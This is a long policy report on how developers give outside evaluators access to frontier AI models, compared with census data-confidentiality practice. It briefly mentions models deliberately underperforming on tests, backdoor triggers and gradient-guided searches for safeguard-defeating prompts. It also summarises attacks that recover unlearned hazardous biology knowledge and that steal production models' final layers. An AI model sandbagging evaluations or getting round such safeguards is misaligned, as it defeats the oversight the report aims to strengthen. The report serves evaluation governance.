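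Outsiders can use white-box methods without being given a model's weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its weights. A developer could provide this through a special interface, at its own offices, or on secure hardware. In practice, then, the developer mainly has to decide which operations to allow.

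### What each addition lets an evaluator find

A version without refusals lets evaluators measure what a model can do when its safeguards don't block the answer. If the ordinary version refuses to troubleshoot a virus experiment, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have done so correctly. If the version without refusals gets the answer right, only the safeguards prevent customers from getting that answer from the model.

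*Reasoning traces*, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer, help explain failures. They may show that a model misread the question, lacked a tool, or decided not to help. An evaluator who sees only the final answer might count all three as a lack of ability. But a trace may omit something that influenced the answer, so a harmless-looking trace doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

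*Log-probabilities* are the logarithms of the model's probabilities of choosing each possible word or part of a word. Suppose a model gives the correct one-letter answer to a dangerous question 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks 50 times has a 0.98^50, or 36%, chance of never seeing that answer. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the 2% from a single request. This matters because a model with millions of users may get the same question thousands of times.

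Further training on a small set of examples, known as *fine-tuning*, can bring out abilities that the developer has suppressed. It shows what a model might do for someone who stole it, or for customers if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. It can also indicate whether a model scored poorly because it lacks the ability being tested.

*Activations* are the numbers that pass through a model's internal layers. Evaluators can check them for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test, or alter them to see how its behaviour changes. *Gradients* show how a small change to an input would affect the output, so software can use them to guide a search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think white-box access makes some hidden faults much easier to find, such as a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular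 trigger.

Information about a model can keep evaluators from misreading a result. For example, if they see the developer's standing instructions, they can tell whether the model refused because of its training or because of an instruction not to discuss the subject.

None of this access helps much unless evaluators have time to use it. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run only tests they already have. They rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat one that failed for technical reasons. Log-probabilities can save some time by reducing the number of runs needed, but other kinds of access take longer to use. If a developer delivers thousands of pages of internal records on the first day of a five-day test, evaluators can use very little of that information.

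### Evidence that deeper access changes the findings

As far as the public knew, outside audits of leading closed models had relied on black-box access and fairly general documents when Casper and colleagues criticized this approach in early 2024. Their main objection was that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and parts of words has 10^100 possible prompts of 20 items. Black-box testers therefore have to guess which prompts matter and can easily miss rare failures. They also can't study the model and its filters separately.

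*From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* makes a more favourable case for black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. It also notes that black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access. These are good reasons to always include black-box tests, but they don't show that such tests are enough.

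The best direct comparison is in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025). They applied eight methods of *unlearning*, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Including one model made by other researchers, they had 65 versions that were supposed to have lost hazardous biology knowledge to varying degrees.

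They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five used only prompts, as a black-box tester would. The other six changed the model itself by altering its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The table shows how the original model and the best version from three of the unlearning methods scored on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would get about 25%.

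| Model | Before any attack | After best prompt attack | After best attack that changed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After representation rerouting, an attacker able to change the model could still recover most of the knowledge, but an evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that almost all of it was gone. Fine-tuning took no more than 128 examples and 16 rounds of adjustment. On six of the eight methods, a single round raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

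In the first row, the original model had no hidden abilities, and changing it revealed no more than prompting did. Deeper access seems to matter most when a developer claims to have removed or suppressed an ability.

This is a problem for developers who hope to make an open-weight model safe by removing its dangerous knowledge before release, much as an agency alters microdata before publishing them. The version that best resisted tampering often struggled to write fluently, so it had little practical value. Statisticians would call this a low-risk release with very low utility.

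For closed models, the evidence is less direct, because an ordinary customer may have no way to change the weights. Che and colleagues therefore asked whether evaluators could use fine-tuning to anticipate attacks from prompts that nobody had tried yet. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of them, it also matched or beat a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute supplied and most of the team hadn't seen.

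A low score after fine-tuning is therefore fairly reassuring, but a high score is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning raised the rerouted model's score to 66%, while no prompt raised it above 28%, so the higher figure could greatly overstate the danger from customers who can only prompt the model. The experiment also used versions of one small model, and much larger models may behave differently.

### What an outsider could take

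Even limited access can reveal more than a developer intends. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 by sending requests through the company's ordinary paid service. For less than $200, they also worked out the size of an internal dimension of a newer model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They estimated that recovering that model's whole final layer would cost under $2,000.

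The final layer is a small part of a model, and nobody could run a copy of the model with that layer alone. But the companies had been keeping such details secret. The attack worked on services that let customers adjust or see some of the numbers behind the model's choice of words. Like the census reconstruction, it combined many answers that each looked harmless.

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before extracting the layers and deleted the data afterwards. They also told the affected companies about the attack, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make it harder or more expensive. An evaluator with AL2 access might still receive the kind of detail that a company has withdrawn from customers, so the developer needs to know what that evaluator could calculate from it.

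Hurel and colleagues surveyed a broader range of risks through a taskforce they ran at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The taskforce held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts. It rated kinds of access on seven security risks: theft of the model, rebuilding it from knowledge of how the developer made it, tampering, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. It also rated how much each kind of access could contribute to real-world attacks. The table shows part of the resulting matrix, with a dash where the taskforce gave no rating.

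| Access | Theft | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and seeing outputs | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Seeing evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

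The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call "merely indicative". A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that an evaluator is likely to attempt one. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real incidents the report cites didn't involve evaluators.

Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and for protections that match the particular risk, even though Google funded their project and a developer might welcome many reasons to restrict outsiders. Their report includes a disclaimer that its views aren't necessarily Google's.

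The matrix also doesn't compare an evaluator's access with what customers already have. It rates sending requests as a high risk for bypassing safeguards, but any customer can send requests to a model that is already on sale. The extra risk comes from access that customers don't have, such as access to an unreleased model or a version without refusals. A developer using the matrix should therefore ask what an evaluator could do that a paying customer couldn't.

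### What the European code asks for and how long evaluators get

The most detailed official terms for evaluators' access are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or they can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early.

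The code requires that evaluators get "adequate" access, which can include, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, reasoning traces and the model version with the fewest safeguards. They must also get relevant information, enough computing power, and engineering help to fix faults that might lower a model's score. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, although Charnock and colleagues describe it as a requirement.

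Both sides have confidentiality obligations. Evaluators must have security procedures and agree to protect commercial secrets. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, which helps keep secret tests from being exposed.

The code also says that, after release, an adequate number of independent evaluators should get free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, but longer delays are allowed in exceptional cases, such as when the findings would materially increase the danger.

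Evaluators have often had much less than 20 business days with a model before its release. According to Charnock and colleagues, those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. Sonnet 4 came out before the code, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after it. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

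SecureBio also had less time than the code's figure for each of its two tests in 2026. It had eight days with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 16 weekdays after SecureBio first received it.

A team repeating a test it has already built may not need 20 days. A longer period also increases the risk that the model will change during testing, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. If SecureBio had spent the whole period on the first version, its findings would have described a model that nobody could buy. Developers should therefore reserve some of the time for retesting the version they intend to release.

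### Choosing access for one question

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) use the term "minimal sufficient access" for giving researchers the access their work requires while limiting the spread of dangerous abilities.

Suppose the developer has used unlearning on a model it plans to sell through its own servers, and says the model no longer has dangerous knowledge of virology. An outside evaluator wants to know whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach.

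The evaluator starts with black-box access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, with the filters off, and gives it a multiple-choice test. If the model scores 60%, the claim is wrong and the evaluator needs no further access. If it scores 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, the knowledge may be gone. But the rerouted model in Che and colleagues' experiment scored about the same before fine-tuning restored most of what it seemed to have lost.

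Fine-tuning is probably the least additional access that could settle the question. The evaluator supplies about 100 training examples and needs the retrained model's test score, but not its activations, original training data or weights.

Fine-tuning might teach the model new facts as well as recover old ones, so the evaluator needs a control, just as the census attack needed a comparison with guessing. The developer could use the same examples to fine-tune a similar model that never learned the material. If the tested model's score rises to 65% and the control's to only 30%, most of the knowledge was still there. If both rise to 35%, the examples probably taught both models the material. If no suitable control exists, the evaluator could fine-tune the model on text unrelated to virology. A large rise in its score would then be hard to explain as new learning, but a small one wouldn't prove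 that the knowledge was gone.

The added risk is that a copy of the model with its dangerous knowledge restored will briefly exist. The RUSI matrix rates changing a model's internals as a high risk for tampering, bypassing safeguards and helping people carry out attacks. But the evaluator needs only a score, so nobody outside the company has to interact with that copy.

The developer can retrain a separate copy on an isolated system, run the fixed test, return the score and delete the copy. This leaves customers' versions unchanged. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logging each session and making login details expire automatically, so that neither the evaluator nor someone who stole its password could come back later to retrain another copy.

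This arrangement protects the model well, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the test honestly. The developer will also see the questions, so the evaluator may not be able to use them again. If the evaluator doesn't accept these terms, one of its staff could supervise the test at the developer's offices. That would take more of both sides' time and let an outsider see a little more, but it wouldn't require handing over the weights.

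### When evaluators don't know what to look for

The example works because the developer made a specific claim that an outsider could test. Many of the most important discoveries don't start with such a claim. Nobody would have requested special access to find out whether a model gave bomb-making instructions in Morse code, because nobody had thought of the question. A backdoor is even harder to find by request, because an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger may see nothing suspicious in the outputs and so have no reason to ask for the activations that could reveal the backdoor.

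Statistical agencies have an easier time than AI developers because they can tell researchers what each confidential file contains. Another practical difficulty is that the access researchers need varies greatly between research areas, as Bucknall and Trager found by reviewing earlier research and interviewing AI researchers. An interface designed around last year's research questions may be useless now.

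Minimum access is therefore reasonable for testing known risks, but it would be a poor rule to apply to all outside testing. A developer could give most evaluators only the access their question requires, and let one or two small teams explore more deeply without a question set in advance. The developer would have to choose these teams with particular care and have them work under tighter security. Exploration would still carry more risk than a single narrow test, and it might find nothing.

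The developer and the other evaluators could also agree beforehand on what would justify deeper access. For example, if a model's score jumped after a harmless change in a question's wording, the evaluator could get log-probabilities within two days. Without such an agreement, they would have to negotiate when the result was already awkward for the developer and the release date was close.

Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had and what methods they used. An evaluator that finds no dangerous ability should therefore report which version it tested, for how long, and what it could see and change. It should also report any requests for access that the developer refused.

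## Vetting people and projects and checking what they publish

An evaluator who can retrain a model or switch off its filters could also misuse it. Before granting that kind of access, a developer has to decide whom to trust, what they may use the model for, and what they may publish. Statistical agencies face the same decisions whenever an outside researcher asks to see confidential records, and many use a checklist called the Five Safes.

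### Five questions about access

The checklist dates from 2003, according to Bailie and Gong, and its original purpose was to help researchers use microdata held by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, express its five headings as questions, which come down to these:

- Projects: Is this an appropriate use of the data, and does the public benefit?
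- People: Who will use the data, and do they have the right skills?
- Settings: How will they reach the data, and can they move them elsewhere?
- Data: Could the agency remove some detail without making the data much less useful?
- Outputs: Do the published results keep people's information confidential?

An agency can loosen some controls if it tightens others. Anyone can download a public file, so the agency can't control who uses it, for what project or in what setting, and has to make the data themselves safe. In a secure research center, it can leave the records detailed because it controls nearly everything else.

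### Getting into a research data center

Suppose an economist at a US university wants to know whether small factories survive after the largest employer in their county closes. She can't follow individual factories in the published statistics, so she asks to use confidential records at a Federal Statistical Research Data Center.

A researcher first discusses a short outline with the administrator of a Federal Statistical Research Data Center (FSRDC), then submits a full proposal. Under the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), she has to explain why public data can't answer her question, write out the equations she plans to estimate, and describe the results she wants to take out of the center. The research must have a statistical purpose, which rules out legal, regulatory and commercial uses. The Bureau also expects proposals to avoid specific policy recommendations,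 and it may reject proposals on sensitive topics.

Her project must benefit the Census Bureau as well. The Bureau recognises 13 kinds of benefit, such as helping it understand errors in its data. Business records usually include federal tax information, so she must offer at least two of these benefits, and the Internal Revenue Service also reviews her request. The Bureau requires a benefit because the law lets outsiders see the records only as temporary staff who help with its work. In the UK, by contrast, *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model*, by the statistics regulator OSR, defines safe projects as those that the data's owners approve for the public good.

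Once the Bureau approves the project, the economist applies for Special Sworn Status, which involves fingerprinting, a background investigation and an interview. Both citizens and foreigners must have lived in the United States for at least 36 of the previous 60 months. The Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) warns that disclosing confidential information can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Title 13 itself sets the fine at only $5,000, but the Congressional Research Service notes that fines in a general federal statute may supersede it. The Bureau tells applicants that nobody has a right to this status, however useful their expertise.

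At the center, the economist works on a computer with no hard drive or internet connection, and the records stay on the Bureau's servers. She can't bring in a laptop or a memory stick. She may use her phone to play music stored on it but not to text. She may not let in a colleague who has forgotten a badge, take handwritten notes out of the center, or discuss unreleased results outside it, even with a co-author who has sworn the same oath. Telling someone that a particular company is in the data counts as a disclosure. The Bureau's systems log her computer use, and she has to record every printout that contains tax data and note when she shreds it.

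Some researchers can work remotely, but the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* rules this out for projects that use tax data and requires all new researchers to start inside a center. The economist will therefore have to travel to one. Nobody may work on a project from abroad.

### What reviewers let out

Bureau staff check every result before it leaves. A handbook that the Census Bureau issued in 2023 sets out the main rules.

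| What the rule limits | Typical requirement |
|---|---|
| Small groups | At least three people, households or firms behind every figure. For business tax data, at least 10 firms for a state and 100 for a ZIP code |
| Precision | Averages and model results have four significant digits. Counts from 15 to 99 go to the nearest 10, and smaller ones appear only as "fewer than 15" |
| Volume | A review board must approve more than 5,000 estimates from one sample, or more than one estimate for every 30 people or firms |

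If the economist's sample has 1,200 firms, she can release 40 estimates before she needs the board's approval. The Bureau adds up the estimates across her requests, so she can't avoid the limit by splitting them. It limits the number of estimates because every extra figure from the same records makes reconstruction attacks, like the one on the 2010 census, easier.

Reviewers also check groups that the economist doesn't report. Suppose she reports that 40 firms have an average of 50 workers, then drops two of them and reports an average of 51 for the other 38. The totals are 2,000 and 1,938, so the two dropped firms together employ 62 people, and each owner can work out the other's workforce from their own. Rounding the 40 and 38 makes the subtraction harder. The reviewers also treat the two dropped firms as a group, which is below the minimum of three firms.

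Words can reveal information too. The Bureau warns researchers about comments in their code such as "Only a few observations were dropped here". Researchers who need results quickly for a conference can ask to release only the sign and statistical significance of each effect, which reviewers approve faster.

### What the protection costs

The Bureau estimates that its review of a proposal takes up to 12 weeks and that sworn status then takes at least three to four months. The economist can therefore expect to wait about half a year before she sees any data, and longer if other agencies have to approve the project. A typical set of results takes another six weeks to clear. Centers also charge fees that vary by location. Researchers who link their own data on individuals to the Bureau's records pay at least $25,000 per dataset, at 2024 prices.

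It is hard to tell how many breaches vetting and checking prevent. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, report no evidence that researchers in secure facilities have smuggled out raw data by hiding it in ordinary statistical results. They think researchers have little reason to try, because they can already see the data. This is encouraging, although any successful smuggling would have gone undetected.

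The centers may get busier now that the Bureau can't use noise in its official products. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) suggests that small communities that lose published figures may have to rely on secure data centers or similar arrangements. But the centers are a poor replacement for missing tables, because the Bureau wants mainly results from statistical models and won't release large tables that the researcher didn't describe in the approved proposal. A county planner's table of the number of seven-year-olds in each school district, for example, is the kind of output that the centers discourage.

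The ban's exemption for outside researchers matters to academics who study small areas, because the Bureau often requires added noise in results for places with fewer people than the least populous state. But Hart reports that the Bureau was still reviewing how to treat joint projects that directly involve its own staff.

### Objections to the Five Safes

*The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) describes the checklist as the default approach to governing confidential data in several countries. The much more critical *Not fit for Purpose* (2020) argues that the Five Safes is disconnected from existing legal protections, gives agencies no reason to prefer strong technical measures over weak ones, and treats risk as if it never changed.

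The complaint about changing risk is the most serious one for anyone who publishes information they can't take back. The 2010 census tables passed the Bureau's checks, then became more dangerous as computing and commercial data improved. An agency may also need to review a project again, even if it was safe when approved, when someone else publishes results from the same records.

Bailie and Gong attribute some of the confusion to people mixing up the checklist's theory of where risk comes from with advice on how to manage it. The word "safe" probably adds to the confusion, because it makes each heading sound like a test that a release can pass, and the checklist has no pass mark. The checklist is still a good way to notice that nobody has thought about something, such as the setting.

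### When the output is a trained model

The economist's results are easy to check because they are few and a person can read them. Ritchie and colleagues point out that a machine learning model may have millions of parameters in a file that nobody can read. Some kinds of model store part of their training data, so a researcher might unknowingly take confidential records out of the building. An attacker who gets the model might also recreate something close to the original records.

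Checkers don't agree on what would count as a disclosure. For example, a relative might recognise a blurred image of a patient's face extracted from a model, even though the image isn't the patient's actual record. Deliberate data smuggling is also more plausible with a model than with a small table, because a whole medical image can be valuable and is easier to hide among millions of numbers.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest possible controls, such as letting only highly trusted researchers build these models or having experts review the code, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. Researchers seldom need to release a finished model, so a center can examine each one closely.

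AI evaluators would create the same difficulty if they wanted to take a model they had fine-tuned out of the developer's system. In the earlier virology example, only a test score left the system, and anyone can check a test score at a glance.

### How AI programmes vet people

AI developers run two main kinds of vetted programme. One kind lets trusted customers use a powerful model for their own work, and the other brings in outsiders to test it.

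Anthropic's programme for trusted customers, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026, when the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. In its November announcement of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic invited organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access. OpenAI's equivalents include GPT-5.5 Trusted Access for Cyber, which is for security researchers and companies. The table compares these schemes with a research data center and with SecureBio's tests of unreleased models.

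| | Research data center | Trusted customers | SecureBio's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Statistical research that benefits the Bureau | Mostly security work, plus biomedical research for Mythos 5.2 | Measuring dangerous abilities and testing safeguards |
| People | Researchers who pass a background check and swear an oath | Organisations and experts whom the developer accepts | An evaluator that discloses its funding and conflicts of interest |
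| Settings | Isolated computers, with some remote access | The developer's servers, reached from the customer's workplace | The developer's servers, for a limited period |
| Data or model | Detailed records without names | A more capable or less restricted model than the public gets | An unreleased model, with and without safeguards where possible |
| Outputs | The Bureau checks every result | No shared standard | SecureBio writes its own report, and the developer can flag business secrets |

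The column for trusted customers is the vaguest because developers set their own terms. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from June 2026, notes that some security researchers are unsure what kind of access they have or how freely they may test the model. It asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how someone who is excluded can appeal. A developer could answer most of these questions on one page, listing who qualifies, what access they get, what the developer logs and what users may publish.

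Logging is harder for AI developers than for the Census Bureau. The Bureau can record everything the economist does because her questions aren't secret from it. An evaluator may need to keep test questions secret from the developer, since a company that sees a test can train its next model to pass it. A developer can reasonably log who connected, when, and how much they used the model, but store the contents of a test only with the evaluator's permission. It has a stronger case for monitoring the content of trusted customers' use, because the main worry with them is misuse.

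Academics outside both kinds of programme mostly use a model as ordinary customers do. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that some developers subsidised researchers' use of their models. But researchers often couldn't get the version of a model from before its final training, or examine its filters separately. Developers also didn't make changes to their models clear enough, which made studies hard to repeat. Harrington and Vermeulen's deeper objection was that a developer that selects researchers can favour work that suits its own priorities or threatens its business less.

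The Census Bureau has a milder version of the same conflict. It chooses projects that benefit its own programmes, and it requires proposals to support public trust in the Bureau. An awkward study of census errors could meet that requirement, since the Bureau accepts finding errors as a benefit, but a nervous official could also cite the requirement to reject the study.

### Leaks and exclusions

The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 shows how vetting can fail without a safe setting. Meta took applications from researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. About a week after it began taking them, someone posted a link to the complete model on the message board 4chan.

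Meta had controlled the people and the projects but not the setting, since each recipient used their own computer. More careful vetting would have helped only a little. If 1,000 approved people each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a file, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. The Census Bureau also approves many researchers, but it never lets them take a copy of the records home.

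Strict vetting can also shut out people who could do useful work. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company suspended access for every customer because complying any other way would have been difficult. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that customers regained access on July 1. The order considered only nationality, so it applied to a British hospital's security team as well as a hostile government's hackers.

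The research data centers also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their skill or honesty. An expert on American factories who lives in Canada can't use them, and a student without funding may not be able to afford the fees.

Leaks get far more attention than wrongly rejected applications, because nobody sees the research that the rejected applicants would have done. Reviewers therefore have an incentive to refuse borderline applications. Publishing the number of applications, refusals and appeals, with typical waiting times, would at least make excessive refusals visible.

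### AEF-1 and the developer's review

Evaluators have begun to write down what they expect from developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers access, conflicts of interest, independence, transparency and sensitive information. SecureBio has published how it meets each part.

SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get, and another without filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge some risk, it says so in its public report. It may accept payment from a company to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses whether it was paid. It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and writing.

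It also protects its tests from the companies whose models take them. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the shared tasks, since a gap could mean that a model has seen the shared ones. Companies get only summary scores, so they can't tell which tasks to train on.

SecureBio shows the developer its report before publication. The developer may point out confidential business information, but it may not remove results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio separately withholds hazardous material, which it identifies using an existing list of requests that models should refuse, or by taking advice from academics, civil society and governments, or both. If it redacts anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

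Suppose SecureBio finds that a filter missed 12 of 40 requests about evading checks on DNA orders. SecureBio should withhold the 12 prompts whether or not the developer asks. The name of the company that supplied the filter might be a legitimate business secret. SecureBio should publish the failure rate, because readers need it to judge the safeguards and it isn't hazardous or secret enough to remove.

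A developer could still try to hide an embarrassing result in ways that are harder to catch. It could call the failure rate confidential because the filter is proprietary, or delay the review until the release is no longer news. It could stop inviting an evaluator that had embarrassed it. SecureBio can refuse payment that depends on its findings, but it can't test the next unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

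The Census Bureau's output rules are better protected against this kind of pressure. A group of two firms fails the minimum of three whether or not the result flatters the Bureau. Few hazards in an AI report can be reduced to a number like that, but before testing, an evaluator and a developer can agree on the kinds of material the developer may ask to remove, a deadline, and an outside referee for disputes. If the developer asks to remove another kind of material after seeing a bad result, the referee will have good reason to be suspicious.

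### Testing without an invitation

Some researchers will want to test a developer's products without asking first, however well it runs its programmes. They might distrust the selection process, or be investigating a problem that the company would rather ignore. But a researcher who repeatedly tries to make a model produce dangerous answers may look exactly like an attacker, and most developers can close the account under their terms of service.

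A *safe harbour* is a promise that protects people who test in good faith. It needs to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a researcher who loses access halfway through a study can't finish it. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers' existing promises might not be enough to stop legal fears from discouraging research, and that few of the companies had adequate appeals processes. They recommended broader safe harbours and faster appeals for researchers.

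Attackers could claim to be doing research, but a safe harbour can deal with much of this problem by basing protection on what testers do instead of on their credentials. A developer could require testers to report serious flaws to it promptly, avoid harming anyone, and stop once they have shown that a problem exists. An attacker who sold a prompt that exploits a flaw would lose the protection. The extra risk is also modest because these testers have only the access that any customer can buy.

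The European code of practice includes a promise of this kind for evaluators who follow certain rules, but it binds only the companies that sign. A developer's promise also can't stop a prosecutor or a third party from taking legal action, so governments would have to provide protection against that.

### Government testers who publish little

Governments can demand access that no independent researcher would get, but they don't always share what they learn. The June 2026 executive order on AI asks developers to let the US government examine certain models before any other trusted partner does. Participation is officially voluntary, and the threshold for which models are covered is classified. According to Lawfare, the preview can begin up to 30 days before release. The administration wouldn't disclose details of how the system works, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release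 Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

Some secrecy is reasonable, because an adversary could learn what to look for from a precise description of the abilities that worry the government. But outsiders also can't find out how many models officials have tested, how long they had to test them, or whether they asked a company to change anything, even though this information wouldn't help an attacker much.

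Other governments have been more open. The UK's AI Security Institute published a full paper on GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking abilities two weeks after the model's release. RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out the AI Office's legal basis for requesting information and evaluating models. Even so, RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it also regulates them.

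### Who should choose the researchers?

Developers have good arguments for choosing testers themselves. They know their systems best, they can act quickly, and they suffer if someone leaks the model. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents them, says that in "appropriate contexts" outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, provide independent methods and add expertise. But a company with something to hide would also decide which contexts are appropriate. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which companies write and grade their own tests.

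Governments are the best candidates to vet people for the most dangerous work because they can run background checks and threaten leakers with prison. But the events of June 2026 showed that a government can quickly change who is allowed in, for reasons that applicants can't see or challenge.

An independent body would have less of a stake in the results, but it would need money and the power to make developers cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum helping to start it. Pooling the money would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator by withdrawing payment, but that company could still refuse the evaluator access to its next model.

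Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study risks to society. Researchers apply to a national regulator, so the platform doesn't choose who gets access. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they need the data and can keep it secure. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

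If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would create significant security problems or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must also propose another way to meet the researcher's needs. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

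Article 40 already covers some AI products. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a request by two European research and advocacy groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, for Microsoft's data on how the public used its Copilot chatbot. But Article 40 gives researchers access to a platform's data, and letting them test an unreleased model or switch off its safeguards would require new rules. Its definition of a research organisation could also exclude groups that combine research with campaigning, and its independence rule would be a problem for commercial testing firms.

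Even so, the division of power in Article 40 seems better than leaving everything to one party. For AI, an independent body could choose the evaluators and approve their questions. The developer would still control the setting, with its model on its own servers, and could object to a request on a few listed grounds. The government would vet people who needed the most dangerous kinds of access.

The rule that an objector must offer an alternative would also improve the review of draft reports. A developer that wanted to delete a paragraph about a failed safeguard would have to suggest wording that removed the hazard and kept the finding. If it couldn't, the evaluator and the referee would have some evidence about whether hazard was its real reason for objecting.

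## Confirming a result without releasing its hazardous part

When a developer replaces a hazardous paragraph with safer wording, readers have to trust that the new wording is accurate. Several methods let someone confirm a result without the developer publishing the material behind it. Statistical agencies use one of them for researchers who need answers from records they are not allowed to see.

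### Testing a program on fake records and running it on real ones

The agency first makes a file of synthetic records with the same columns as the confidential file. A researcher writes and debugs her program on the synthetic file. She then sends it to the agency, whose staff run it on the real records, check the results and return those that pass. If software does most of this work, statisticians call the system a validation server.

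The Census Bureau offered a service like this for its Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database, an artificial version of its records on US workplaces from 1976 to 2000. Researchers used the file on a server at Cornell University, and the Bureau could run their finished programs on the real records. They didn't need the background check or the trips to a research center. But the file left out locations, so the economist who wanted to study factories in counties that had lost their largest employer couldn't have used it.

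A synthetic file preserves only the patterns that its makers put into their statistical model. Suppose that in the real records, 12% of small factories fail within two years of a large closure nearby, compared with 8% elsewhere. If the model left out closures, the two rates will be about the same in the synthetic file. Running the program on the real records would show the difference, but a researcher who saw no effect in the synthetic file might never request that run. Each request also takes staff time, and each answer adds to what an attacker could use to reconstruct the records.

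The Commerce Department's 2026 ban on adding noise makes new files of this kind hard to release, but made-up records that copy only the format of the real ones would still be enough to test a program.

The researcher has to trust the agency to run her program as written and return the true answer. It is easier to trust the Census Bureau to do this than an AI developer with a product to sell, so outsiders will want stronger evidence from developers.

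### A signed statement from the developer

The easiest evidence to provide is a signed statement, or attestation, that the developer's internal results don't contradict an outside evaluator's. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model is no better than an ordinary biologist at a dangerous task. The evaluator sends the developer this conclusion and says what would contradict it, for example any internal test in which the model beat ordinary biologists by more than 5 percentage points. A named executive has staff search the company's records and, if they find no such result, signs a statement saying so. The evaluator publishes the statement with its report.

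An executive can sign a statement that the withheld results support the published conclusion, so no hazardous material has to leave the company. The statement doesn't prove that the conclusion is right, but if the executive is lying, the lie is specific and has their name on it. The wording matters, because an executive who never looked could truthfully say "We are not aware of any contradictory result." Evaluators should ask for the statement every time, because if a company that usually signs refuses once, readers will suspect that the withheld results don't support the conclusion.

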